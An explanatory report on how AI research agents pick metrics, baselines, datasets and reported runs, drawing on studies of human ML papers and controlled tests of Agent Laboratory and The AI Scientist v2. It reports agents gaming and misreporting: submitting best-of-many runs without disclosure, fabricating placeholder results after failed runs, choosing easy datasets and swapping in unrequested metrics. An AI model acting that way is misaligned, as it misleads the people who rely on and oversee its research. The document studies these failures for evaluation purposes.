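# How AI research agents choose their own metrics, baselines and comparisons

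## What an agent has to decide when no metric is given

A research agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs experiments through software tools, with little or no human help. Since 2024, several groups have built agents that take a project from a question to a finished paper, mostly in machine learning, where experiments need only computers. *FARS* (2026) describes a system that produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each.

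Most tests of AI research agents set a target in advance. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how the best-known ones work. MLE-bench consists of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The agent receives a description and some data, trains a model and submits its predictions, which a program scores against hidden answers. MLRC-Bench lets the agent invent its own method, but a hidden test still determines whether that method is better. In both, the agent has no say in how success is measured. Even so, the score depends on the number of attempts allowed. OpenAI's o1-preview reached the level of a Kaggle medal in 16.9% of its attempts at MLE-bench, and in 34.1% of cases when it had eight attempts and needed only one success.

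An open-ended task is a research question without a fixed metric, dataset, baseline or correct answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set two such tasks, taken from the central questions of two unpublished papers. They gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage for each, then asked the papers' original authors to grade the results. No program could have scored them, because nobody had told the agents what to measure. The agents chose the data, the comparisons and the findings to base their papers on. Human researchers face the same decisions and often make them in their own favour.

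### The decisions in order

Suppose someone asks an agent to find a better way to train a small classifier on mislabelled data. The classifier is a program that sorts photographs of skin marks into two categories, harmless and cancerous. Some of the training labels are wrong because doctors disagree or make mistakes. The agent's idea is to give less weight during training to the photographs whose labels are hardest for the classifier to fit, on the theory that those labels are wrong. The agent and its results are invented, but the research field is real, and published papers in it answer the questions below in different ways.

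The agent first needs a dataset. It could use a benchmark, which is a dataset with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods, or it could take clean data and corrupt the labels itself. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) covers seven medical datasets and three kinds of labelling error: random flips, flips that depend on what the image looks like, and real mistakes by human annotators. The ten existing methods tested did much worse under heavy error and under real-world error, so flipping a few labels at random is a legitimate test but probably an easy one.

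Next, the agent must split the data. It trains the classifier on the training set, chooses among versions of a method using a validation set kept out of training, and uses the test set for one final score. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, treat repeated use of the test set as equivalent to training on it, because trying many versions there and keeping the best one fits the method to the test set. If the data is mislabelled, the validation labels may be wrong too. According to *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), many earlier experiments tuned their methods on 10,000 correctly labelled images, which the problem assumes are unavailable. The same paper offers a proof that a small validation set containing wrong labels is good enough. The agent must also decide how much data to hold back, and *Early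 Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) gives the conventional range as 5% to 30%.

The metric is the formula that turns a classifier's outputs into a score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from the criterion, the quality the formula stands in for, and warns that people who confuse the two can no longer ask whether the formula fits. The usual metric is accuracy, the share of photographs the classifier gets right. Balanced accuracy calculates this share separately for harmless and cancerous marks and averages the two, so the rarer category counts as much as the common one.

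The agent's fourth decision is which baseline, or existing method, to compare its own method against. The fifth is how much effort to spend tuning that baseline, which means trying out settings such as how fast the classifier learns. A baseline is weak if it is outdated, badly tuned or given fewer resources than the new method. Tuning takes computing time, and a stronger baseline makes the agent's own method look less impressive.

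The agent also has to choose random seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the classifier's starting values, and the same method scores a little differently with each one. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates "seed hacking" by giving a "new method" a few hand-picked results and a "baseline" three random ones. All the results come from the same 500 runs, so neither method is actually better.

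The agent must also decide which runs to report. Selective reporting means running several comparisons and showing only the favourable ones. In work on mislabelled data, the agent faces a similar choice even within a single run, because a network tends to learn the general pattern first and memorise the wrong labels later, so its score rises and then falls. *FINE Samples for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) follows both of the field's customs: some tables give the score of the version that did best on a validation set, while others give the best and last scores on the test set. *Friends and Foes in Learning from Noisy Labels* (2021) argues for reporting only the last version, because real users seldom have a validation set. Each custom has its defenders, but the best test score overstates every method's performance because it uses the test set to choose which version to report.

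Last, the agent has to decide when to stop. It can stop when its planned experiments are done, when its budget runs out, or when its results look good.

Eight decisions with two reasonable options each would give 256 versions of the study. Statisticians use the term "forking paths" for situations where different defensible choices lead from the same data to different conclusions. A researcher who makes only one set of choices may never notice the others. P-hacking is trying analyses, deliberately or carelessly, until one gives a statistically significant result and then reporting that one. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. Thirty independent tests of an effect that does not exist will produce at least one "significant" result about 79% of the time.

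### One method, several verdicts

Suppose the agent's test set has 1,000 photographs, 900 of harmless marks and 100 of cancerous ones. Averaged over five seeds, ordinary training with default settings classifies 864 of the harmless marks and 50 of the cancerous ones correctly, while the agent's method classifies 891 and 40 correctly. The method's accuracy is higher, at 93.1% against 91.4%. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracies on the two classes, is lower, at 69.5% against 73.0%. The method does worse on cancerous marks because they are rare and therefore hard to fit, so it mistakes many of them for labelling errors and learns less from them.

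The agent could next replace the baseline with a published method designed for wrong labels and tune it as carefully as its own. That method reaches 93.6% accuracy. Finally, the agent could repeat the first comparison on a second dataset, where the label errors come from real annotators.

| Comparison | Agent's method | Competitor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, against ordinary training | 93.1% | 91.4% | +1.7 |
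| Balanced accuracy, against ordinary training | 69.5% | 73.0% | −3.5 |
| Accuracy, against a tuned published method | 93.1% | 93.6% | −0.5 |
| Accuracy, against ordinary training, second dataset | 84.0% | 85.2% | −1.2 |

Reporting only the best seed can reverse the result in the third row. If the five runs of the agent's method scored 91.9%, 92.5%, 93.1%, 93.7% and 94.3%, an agent that reported only the highest score would turn a deficit of 0.5 points into a lead of 0.7. A paper based on the first row alone would also claim an improvement, even though every number in it would be correct.

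### Arbitrary, incompetent, self-serving, fabricated

Suppose a paper reports that its new method raises accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1%. Four quite different sequences of events could have led to that claim.

The agent may have used accuracy because most papers do, or because accuracy came first in a list. That choice would be arbitrary but reasonable if the two categories were of similar size. Or the agent may have overlooked that nine in ten photographs are harmless, so a program that calls everything harmless scores 90%. That would be incompetence, because an expert would object to the choice before seeing any result. The agent may also have computed both metrics, seen that balanced accuracy got worse, and left it out. Finally, it may have made up the 93.1% without completing the run.

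An agent's choice of metric is self-serving if it depends on the result, so that the agent would have reported the other metric had the scores been reversed. Experimenters can test for this directly without deciding whether a language model has motives. Luo and colleagues designed a task on strings of coloured shapes, with two metrics that are equally good by construction. One metric gives more weight to strings with many different shapes, the other to strings with many different colours. The experimenters then corrupted part of the test labels so that the two metrics would disagree. With errors among the shape-rich strings, a simple classifier scored 68.0% on the shape metric and 71.5% on the colour metric; with errors among the colour-rich strings, it scored 66.6% and 61.6%. An agent that picks whichever metric gives the higher score will switch metrics between the two conditions, while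 one with a fixed habit will keep the same metric. If the habit is to take the first option, reordering the list will reveal it.

Luo and colleagues describe a similar test for the choice of runs. They take five finished experiments, reverse their test scores while leaving the training and validation scores alone, and ask the system again which experiment should go in the paper. If the answer changes, the selection depends on test scores.

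Outside a laboratory nobody can rerun history this way, so the best evidence is the trace log, which records what an agent planned, ran and saw, including runs it did not report. If the agent wrote down a choice before the results came in, that choice cannot have depended on them. The number of unreported runs also matters, though a large number proves little by itself. For example, in the 2026 study *Inference after coding agents*, Anthropic's model Claude analysed a dataset in about 30 ways, disclosed that it had done so, and declined to lead with the smallest p-value because that would overstate the evidence. Other models, and Claude in other settings, may behave differently. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) summarise a contrasting case from Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents carried out many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result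 for each dataset, and mentioned this in passing or not at all, although their transcripts contained signs that they knew what they were doing.

Incompetence produces a different pattern, because its errors do not reliably favour the agent. *Open-Endedness Bench*, a 2026 analysis of existing agent logs, found that when agents working on a model-training speed record thought they had an improvement, the result truly beat the best so far only 16% of the time. On a chip-design task the figure was 29%. These misreadings flatter the agents, but the agents also built later experiments on many of the false wins, which would make little sense if they knew the wins were false. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the errors ran against the agents. They tested promising hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic data, gave them up, and presented the failures as findings, although the experiments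 were too small or too narrow to support those conclusions. One of the graders, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", which sounds like an accusation of p-hacking. Kirgis and colleagues then read the logs and the code and found no experiment that the agents had hidden or misrepresented. Africa and the Kirgis team can both be right, since a researcher may make every choice after seeing the data and still disclose all of it.

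Agents sometimes fabricate results. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites logs in which agents generated placeholder data after a failed run and reported results as if the analysis had worked. But a fabricated number is easy to confuse with a real one reported in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numerical claims in 18 agent-written submissions against the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in those files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Searching the files for the number alone accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures in their samples, so a checker has to establish which run produced the number. Failing to find a number doesn't prove that the agent invented it either, because an agent may compute a value and never save it.

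Reviewers with full access to the files still have trouble telling incompetence from self-interest. In *FARS*, the human reviewers could see code, logs and raw outputs, and were told to record a formal violation only for deception or for claims that the files contradict. Of the 21 reviews that mentioned fabricated results, 16 also recorded a violation, compared with 22 of the 64 that mentioned flawed experimental design. The design category includes cherry-picked seeds and suppressed runs, which are self-serving, and unequal computing budgets, which may be carelessness.

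### Why evaluators should care

Many people want to know how good agents are at AI research, because forecasts of very rapid AI progress often assume that agents will take it over. On a task with a fixed scorer, they can learn something about the agent's method from a gain of 1.7 points. On an open-ended task, the same gain also depends on eight decisions the agent made about how to test that method.

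Two agents might develop the same method for training on mislabelled photographs. One compares it with ordinary training and reports a gain of 1.7 points. The other compares it with a published competitor that it has tuned, and reports a loss of 0.5 points. A grader who sees only the two papers will probably prefer the first, although the second agent did better research. An agent's choices can also make a method look worse than it is, as when the agent drops a sound idea after a test too small to detect the benefit.

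Making these decisions well is a large part of what researchers do, so an evaluator cannot simply leave them out of the score. Kirgis and colleagues built their study around such skills, including deciding what evidence would settle a question. They chose open-ended tasks because tasks with a fixed metric don't test these skills.

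## Weak baselines and selective metrics in human machine-learning papers

Some researchers have surveyed published machine-learning papers or re-run their experiments to check whether the comparisons hold up. An evaluator needs their findings to judge whether an agent's choices are worse than normal. The findings also describe part of what agents learned from, because language models' training text includes published research. The papers examined date from April 2023 or earlier, so the figures describe that training material better than they describe how researchers behave now.

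### What papers compare against

Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, checked whether papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included the minimum needed to show that a new method is useful. From the 679 papers in the 2017 proceedings, they kept 121 that proposed a new way of learning predictions from labelled examples. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third read it if they disagreed. The reviewers checked only whether a comparison was there, so a badly done one still counted.

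In 110 of the 121 papers (91%), the reviewers found no uninformed baseline, the score a program would get by guessing without looking at the data. Király and colleagues call this very troubling, because a new method and all its rivals could in principle be worse than guessing. That seems a bit strong, since readers can work out that guessing scores 10% on a test set with ten equally common categories. The omission does more harm on lopsided data such as the skin photographs, where high accuracy can mean very little.

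Only 66 of the 121 papers (55%) compared the new method with a state-of-the-art one. Of the other 55, three explained why they didn't, and about 70% offered a reasonable substitute. Four papers used a formal statistical test to compare methods. Thirty-nine gave confidence intervals, which are ranges meant to show how uncertain a score is, but none explained how it calculated them.

The reviewers often disagreed about whether a baseline was state of the art. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among the three pairs of reviewers was 0.32, 0.39 and 0.67 on this question, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 on whether a paper gave confidence intervals. The 55% is therefore a rough estimate, and judging whether a baseline is strong probably takes a specialist.

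*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews attempts to use neural networks to solve the equations that describe how fluids move. Standard programs already solve these equations, so the main reason to use a network is speed. McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper that compared a network's speed with that of a standard solver, leaving out one popular type of network that researchers already knew to be slower. They found 82 papers, and in 76 of them the researchers claimed that the network was faster.

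McGreivy and Hakim then checked these 76 papers against two rules. First, the comparison must be made at either equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver is faster but less accurate on a coarser grid. Researchers often train a network on the output of a very accurate solver, then compare the speed of the less accurate network with the speed of that solver. McGreivy and Hakim point out that, by this reasoning, a solver could be orders of magnitude faster than itself when run on a coarser grid. Second, the standard solver must be an efficient one for the problem at hand.

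Sixty of the 76 papers (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 compared fairly, and two were doubtful. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains. McGreivy and Hakim gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so 79% is unlikely to be a big overestimate for the papers they found, but it covers only one area of machine learning.

### What happens when someone tunes the baseline

A weak baseline doesn't prove that the new method is bad, since it might have beaten a strong baseline too. To find out, somebody has to run the stronger comparison. McGreivy and Hakim did this for ten papers, most of them highly cited. In nine cases their baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the neural network. Five of the ten cases give an idea of the range:

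| Equation | Claimed speed of the network | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes, another paper | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Advection (a fluid carrying something along) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' (a simplified model of flow) | up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
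| Poisson (used to find pressure) | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The same thing happened in metric learning, where researchers train a network to turn images into points so that pictures of the same thing land close together, which is useful for image search. The "metric" in the name is the distance between points, not an evaluation score. Much of the research proposes new losses, which are the quantities that training tries to minimize. Many papers claimed to more than double the performance of the contrastive loss, which dates from 2006.

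Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-ran 13 loss functions published between 2006 and 2019, using the same network and image processing for each. They gave each loss 50 rounds of automatic tuning on validation data and averaged the results of ten training runs. On photographs of birds, the 2006 loss found a correct nearest match for 68.1% of pictures, slightly more than any newer loss. On cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer loss, and on products from an online shop the figures were 73.1% and 76.2%. So over 13 years, accuracy had improved by three or four percentage points on two of the three datasets.

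Musgrave and colleagues also traced the old method's bad reputation, and some of its low scores seem to go back to a single 2016 paper. That paper's code used only a tiny fraction of the available image pairs in each training step, and for a related old method it set one parameter to 1 when the best value is around 0.1. Most later researchers cited the low scores without running the old methods themselves. Other researchers gave their own method a better starting point. In one widely cited 2017 paper, the new method used a network called ResNet50 while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 finds a correct match for 48.7% of the bird pictures and GoogleNet for 41.1%.

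In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues started with 26 papers that proposed neural methods for recommending items such as films or products, all from six conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could get working code and data for 12. For each of these, they kept the original datasets, metrics and procedure, and added older methods for comparison. They tuned each older method by trying 50 combinations of settings. For nearly all the neural methods, they used the settings that the original papers reported as best.

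Simple techniques, such as recommending whatever similar users liked, beat eight of the 12 neural methods. Adding older linear models to the comparison raised the count to 11, and the remaining method was clearly better on only one of its datasets. Results can also depend heavily on how the data is split. SpectralCF was competitive on only one of its three datasets, the one for which its inventors had supplied their own training and test split, which did not resemble a random one. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split that data randomly, SpectralCF did worse than recommending the most popular items to everybody.

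Nobody knows how the other 14 papers would have fared. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), an earlier paper from the same project, found that six of seven neural methods did not consistently beat tuned simple ones. It is sometimes cited as a second source, but the larger study extends it, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues list similar findings by other groups in document retrieval, going back to 2009, and in the prediction of film ratings. In language modelling, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom retuned several network designs in 2017 and found that the LSTM, the older standard design, beat newer ones when properly set up. These findings don't give a failure rate for machine learning as a whole, because people usually re-run a field's experiments when they already suspect a problem. But in each field, much of the claimed gain came from researchers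 putting more effort into one side of the comparison than the other.

### Picking the datasets and the metric

Even with every method properly tuned, a researcher can still choose where to compare them and how to score them. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much this matters. They took a finished study that compared 13 ways of predicting how long cancer patients will survive, on 18 datasets. It was a neutral comparison, without a new method to promote. They then recalculated the ranking under every combination of four choices:

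- which datasets to include (all 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients)
- which of two metrics to use, one that checks only whether patients are in the right order of risk and one that also checks the predicted probabilities
- what score to fill in when a method crashed (four options)
- how to combine scores across datasets (four options)

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others reached second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, still reached third. Ten methods came last or tied for last at least once. The metric and the datasets made the most difference, and the way of handling crashes made the least.

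Trying 288 combinations would be cheating, and Nießl and colleagues doubt that many researchers do it. So they also simulated a researcher who adjusts one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favourite method. The simulated researcher got eight of the 13 methods to their best available rank, and needed no more than two adjustments for 11 methods. Ranks do exaggerate the instability, because two methods can swap places over a negligible difference in score, but researchers do make claims such as "our method ranks first" in their papers.

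In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) ran 13 methods for predicting the next values in a series, such as sales or traffic, on 13 standard datasets. By choosing which four datasets to report, a typical number in this field, a researcher could present six of the 13 methods (46%) as the best and ten (77%) as among the top three. With three datasets, the numbers were seven and 12. With six datasets, ten methods could still make the top three, though Roque and colleagues estimate that going from three datasets to six cuts the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

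Two neural methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. A researcher could have presented Informer as the best method by reporting only a certain set of five datasets, or TCN by reporting only a certain set of six.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, and includes a joke "proposed method" that deletes the first quarter of every series and then applies the baseline. This method clearly beats the baseline on twenty hand-picked datasets, but not on the whole collection. Someone reading a paper that uses twenty datasets can't tell whether the researcher picked them before or after seeing the results.

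The choice of metric can hide differences as well as reverse them. Papers on metric learning usually report how often the nearest image is a correct match. Musgrave and colleagues show that a system scores 100% on this metric whether all ten of its nearest images are correct or only the first is. Another popular metric, normalised mutual information, rises with the number of categories. An untrained GoogleNet scores 23.6 out of 100 on the bird pictures, which have about 200 categories, and 81.2 on the shop products, which have about 20,000. The 12 recommendation papers that Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues re-ran used 18 different datasets and scored lists of 1 to 300 items, mostly without giving a reason.

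This shows what researchers could get away with. Evidence of what they actually do is more indirect, because human researchers rarely leave a record like an agent's trace log. McGreivy and Hakim tried to find such evidence by comparing the 76 papers in which the network beat the standard solver with a random sample of 60 papers on a type of network that is slower than standard solvers, which they had left out of their review. Of the 76 papers, 61 (80%) mentioned speed or computational cost in the abstract. Of the 60, five did, and only seven mentioned it anywhere.

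The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a paper could only get into the winning group by reporting speed. Some of the 60 teams may also have thought that everybody knew their method was slow, or cared about something other than speed. Still, seven out of 60 is very few, given that any user of the method would want to know its speed.

### Why researchers do it

The obvious explanation is incentives. Henderson and Brunskill (2018), in *Distilling Information from a Flood*, observe that researchers gain from beating a baseline and from finding conditions in which it does poorly. They conclude that pooling all of a baseline's published scores would give something like a lower bound on what it can do. McGreivy and Hakim add that conferences reward novelty and positive results, and that careers in scientific machine learning depend on machine learning being useful. They also think good intentions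 play a part, because people trying to find out where machine learning helps are less interested in writing up where it doesn't.

Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues say unequal tuning is probably their most striking observation. Researchers carefully tune their own method but copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper, which may have used different data. The new method may then become the next paper's baseline. In recommender-system research, a neural method called NCF became a standard baseline this way, although older techniques often beat it.

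The more charitable explanation is that fair comparisons are difficult. *A Survey on Accuracy-oriented Neural Recommendation* (2021) attributes the field's trouble partly to neural networks being hard to tune, and partly to the variety of datasets, data splits and metrics, which strongly affect the results. Tuning also takes computing time. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that one neural method took almost five days to train once on a popular dataset of film ratings. Trying 50 settings for a competing method that slow would take most of a year on one machine, and few academic groups can do that.

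Limited compute is a good excuse for not tuning competitors that take a lot of it, but most of the baselines that won the re-runs took little, so it can't explain why researchers skipped them. On the same film dataset, NCF took four hours to train, an older linear method took four minutes, and a more recent linear method took about 12 seconds and was more accurate than NCF. For fluid equations, the most common fix is to run the standard solver on a coarser grid, which takes less computing than the original comparison did.

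Weak baselines are easier to excuse when a field has no agreed baseline. Király and colleagues' reviewers couldn't reliably agree on what counted as state of the art, even when they had the paper to read. McGreivy and Hakim say that even researchers with years of experience struggle to predict which solver will be fastest on a given equation, and that machine-learning researchers often lack that experience. By their account, much of the problem comes from a lack of expertise.

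Nearly all of these errors favour the new method, but publication could produce that pattern even if the errors were honest. Suppose that many teams choose their baselines carelessly, some too weak and some very strong. The teams with weak baselines get a positive result and publish it, while many of the others give up or try something else. Weak baselines would then be overrepresented in published papers. This is a harder way to explain three of the papers in McGreivy and Hakim's review, which compare against a stronger baseline in the results section or the appendix but use a weaker one for the claim in the abstract.

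Selective publication also complicates comparisons between agents and people. The 79% comes from papers that researchers thought worth releasing, nearly all of which had a positive result. In an evaluation like Kirgis and colleagues', graders see the agent's paper whether or not the idea worked. An agent that uses weak baselines less often than published researchers do may therefore be no more careful than they are.

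## Controlled tests of how agents choose benchmarks, metrics and results to report

Unlike human researchers, a research agent can repeat a study a thousand times with a single detail changed. Luo and colleagues used this to examine how two agents choose their datasets and metrics, and which results they report. They also checked whether the agents trained on test data.

The two agents were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, both open source. Each consists of language models and a scaffold, the software that sends the models prompts, runs the code they write and determines the next step. Agent Laboratory works through fixed steps, from a literature review to a written report. Its developers designed it to help human researchers, who can comment at any step or let it run on its own. The AI Scientist v2 develops several versions of an experiment at once, then builds new versions from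 the most promising. At least one of its papers has passed peer review, at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

Luo and colleagues kept the language models that came with each system, except the one that writes code for The AI Scientist v2. They replaced that model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was no longer supported from August 2025, with OpenAI's o3-mini.

### An invented task

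When an agent picks a well-known dataset, experimenters can't easily tell why. It may have judged the dataset suitable or seen its name thousands of times in its training text. It may even remember some of the answers. Luo and colleagues avoided these problems by making up a task that, as far as they know, resembles nothing on the internet.

In the task, which they call Symbolic Pattern Reasoning, each example is a string of symbols, and each symbol has one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule sorts the strings into "accept" and "reject". The rule combines several conditions, and a string must meet all of them. There are four types of condition:

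- how often a shape occurs (exactly three triangles)
- the colour of the symbol in a certain position (the fourth symbol is red)
- whether a count is odd or even (an even number of squares)
- the order in which shapes first appear (the first triangle comes before the first diamond)

The agent has to develop a method that learns to classify strings from labelled examples. Because Luo and colleagues generated every string and label, they knew how hard each dataset was and which labels were wrong, something nobody knows for real photographs of skin marks. But the task has no literature and no experts, so the agents had few of the usual reasons to prefer one dataset or metric over another. An agent that chooses arbitrarily here might choose sensibly when it has those reasons.

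### Which datasets

Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets, each harder than the one before in exactly one way: a more complex rule, a larger set of symbols or longer strings. They replaced the datasets' numbers, 1 to 20, with random five-letter codes and shuffled the list for every run. They put a made-up best-known score next to each code, with higher scores for easier datasets. The agent had to choose four datasets for testing its method. Each system did this 1,000 times with the scores and 1,000 times without them.

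Luo and colleagues stopped the runs early to save computing time. Agent Laboratory ran only through data preparation, because in a pilot study it never changed its choice of dataset after that stage. The AI Scientist v2 only wrote its research plans. Luo and colleagues then sorted the chosen datasets into five levels of difficulty. A system that chose at random would take about 20% from each level.

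| Difficulty | Share of The AI Scientist v2's picks, scores shown | Share of picks, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

The AI Scientist v2 spread its dataset picks about evenly when it didn't have the scores, but nearly half its picks were easy datasets when it did. The scores caused this shift, since nothing else had changed.

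It is less clear that the system was choosing in its own favour. It chose before running any experiments, so its results can't have influenced the choice. The instructions also told it to beat the best-known scores, and there is little room to do that on a dataset where the record is already close to 100%. An agent looking for an easy improvement might do better with a dataset where the record is low.

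The instructions are another problem, because the agent had to justify its choice by explaining how the datasets fitted "your algorithm's strengths", which comes close to asking for favourable ones. It was also told that the aim was a method that works across different string lengths, symbol sets and rules, which calls for varied datasets. The AI Scientist v2 may have followed the first instruction and neglected the second. Luo and colleagues didn't run a version without the phrase about strengths, so nobody knows how much of the 47.1% is due to that phrase.

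Although the instructions asked for datasets, only 350 of the 1,000 plans written with the scores visible named any. Of those written without the scores, 308 did. The percentages therefore describe about a third of the plans.

Agent Laboratory, by contrast, usually took the first four datasets on the list. In the runs with best-known scores, it did so 779 of the 945 times it explicitly chose datasets (82.4%). Without the scores, it did so in 738 of 927 runs (79.6%). There are 4,845 ways to choose four datasets from 20, so an agent choosing at random would almost never pick the first four.

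Since the list was in a new random order each time, taking the first four was a random draw, and Agent Laboratory favoured neither easy nor hard datasets. In practice, lists of datasets are rarely in random order. Search results put popular datasets first, and a table in an earlier paper may put its author's favourites first, so an agent that takes the first few would reproduce the list's bias. Agent Laboratory could also have chosen more carefully, because it had a script for loading the datasets and could have checked the length of the strings.

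Luo and colleagues credit the systems with not picking datasets on which their own methods did well. The experiment can't show this, because the systems had no results when they chose. In *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a short talk about the study, Kasirzadeh (2025) mentions evidence that both systems selected benchmarks inappropriately. If that means choosing easy datasets, it is true only of The AI Scientist v2.

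### Which metric

The metric experiment comes closer to the question of self-interest, because the better choice for the agent depends on how the results turn out. As the first section explained, its two metrics are equally good by construction but disagree on a partly mislabelled test set. For string number i, let sᵢ be the number of different shapes in it and cᵢ the number of different colours, each from 1 to 4. Let rᵢ be 1 if the classifier's answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Then, adding up over all the test strings:

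shape-weighted accuracy = Σ sᵢrᵢ / Σ sᵢ

colour-weighted accuracy = Σ cᵢrᵢ / Σ cᵢ

Suppose a test set has only two strings, one with four shapes in a single colour and one with a single shape in four colours. A classifier that gets only the first string right has a shape-weighted accuracy of 80% and a colour-weighted accuracy of 20%. On a large set where shapes and colours vary equally, the two metrics are almost the same. A simple classifier scored 95.4% on both with the training data.

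Luo and colleagues made two versions of the test set. In one, they flipped the labels of 30% of the strings that contained all four shapes. These strings carry the most weight in the shape metric, so the wrong labels lowered that metric more than the colour metric. In the other, they flipped the labels of 30% of the strings with all four colours, which lowered the colour metric more. They also varied which metric the instructions mentioned first, and ran each system ten times on each of the four combinations.

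| System | Metric mentioned first | Metric with the higher score | Runs reporting shape only | Colour only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Colour | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Shape | Shape | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Colour | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent Laboratory | Colour | Shape | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Colour | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
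| The AI Scientist v2 | Shape | Shape | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Colour | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Colour | Shape | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

When the instructions mentioned the shape metric first, Agent Laboratory reported only that metric in all 20 runs. The colour metric would probably have made the results look better in half of those runs, and an agent trying to look good would have switched to it. The logs show that Agent Laboratory chose its metric while planning, before it had any scores.

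When the instructions mentioned the colour metric first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both metrics. If it had simply picked the first one mentioned, it would have reported only the colour metric, but no run of either system did that, including the 40 in which the colour metric was the favourable one. The order made a difference, but there also seems to be an unexplained preference for the shape metric.

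One row does hint that the agent chose in its own favour. In three of ten runs, Agent Laboratory dropped the colour metric, although it came first in the instructions, and reported only the shape metric, which had the higher score. In the matching row, where the colour metric had the higher score, it never reported just one metric. But the experiment was too small to settle whether the wrong labels influenced the choice. If they had no influence, a split at least as uneven as three against none would still occur about one time in five. With 20 runs in each row and the same proportions, six against none, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in fifty. The published account also doesn't rule out that these three runs, too, fixed their metric in advance.

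The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs. In 16 runs it reported neither, and instead gave the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases, the training loss, or a metric of its own. It was instructed to use "metrics like" the two weighted accuracies, so some freedom is understandable, but it was also instructed to report test performance on "the provided metrics". Training loss is an especially poor substitute because it measures how well a method fits data it has already seen. Luo and colleagues don't report whether the substitutes made the results look better.

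They report no evidence of deliberate misuse, only unexplained choices. That is a fair reading of the table, although 40 runs per system would miss a mild tendency toward misuse.

More recent models are also sensitive to order, at least in some settings. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave language models questions with up to 160 possible answers. As the list grew, the models picked answers nearer the top, although the correct answers were no nearer the top than before. Numbering the options backwards made little difference, so the effect came from an option's position rather than its number. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell a piece of machine-learning research from a version with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation still identified the planted flaw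 92% of the time, so the order often affected its choice even when it understood the problem.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found less preference for early positions. When models and people chose songs from a list, most of the models had little such preference, and the people had a stronger one. These are all simple choices from a list, so they don't show whether a 2026 agent would take the first metric in its instructions, but a careful evaluator would shuffle the options anyway.

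### Which result

The clearest evidence of bias comes from the choice of which experiment to report. Both systems run several experiments, then use a language model as a judge to choose which one to take forward. The question was whether the judge relies on test scores, which should not affect its choice.

Luo and colleagues had the systems carry out complete research projects on a dataset without wrong labels and logged every experiment. From each project they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then ran the test described in the first section, showing the judge each set with its original test scores and again with those scores reversed, so that the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. With 20 projects and ten repetitions, each system made 200 decisions on the original scores and 200 on the reversed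 ones.

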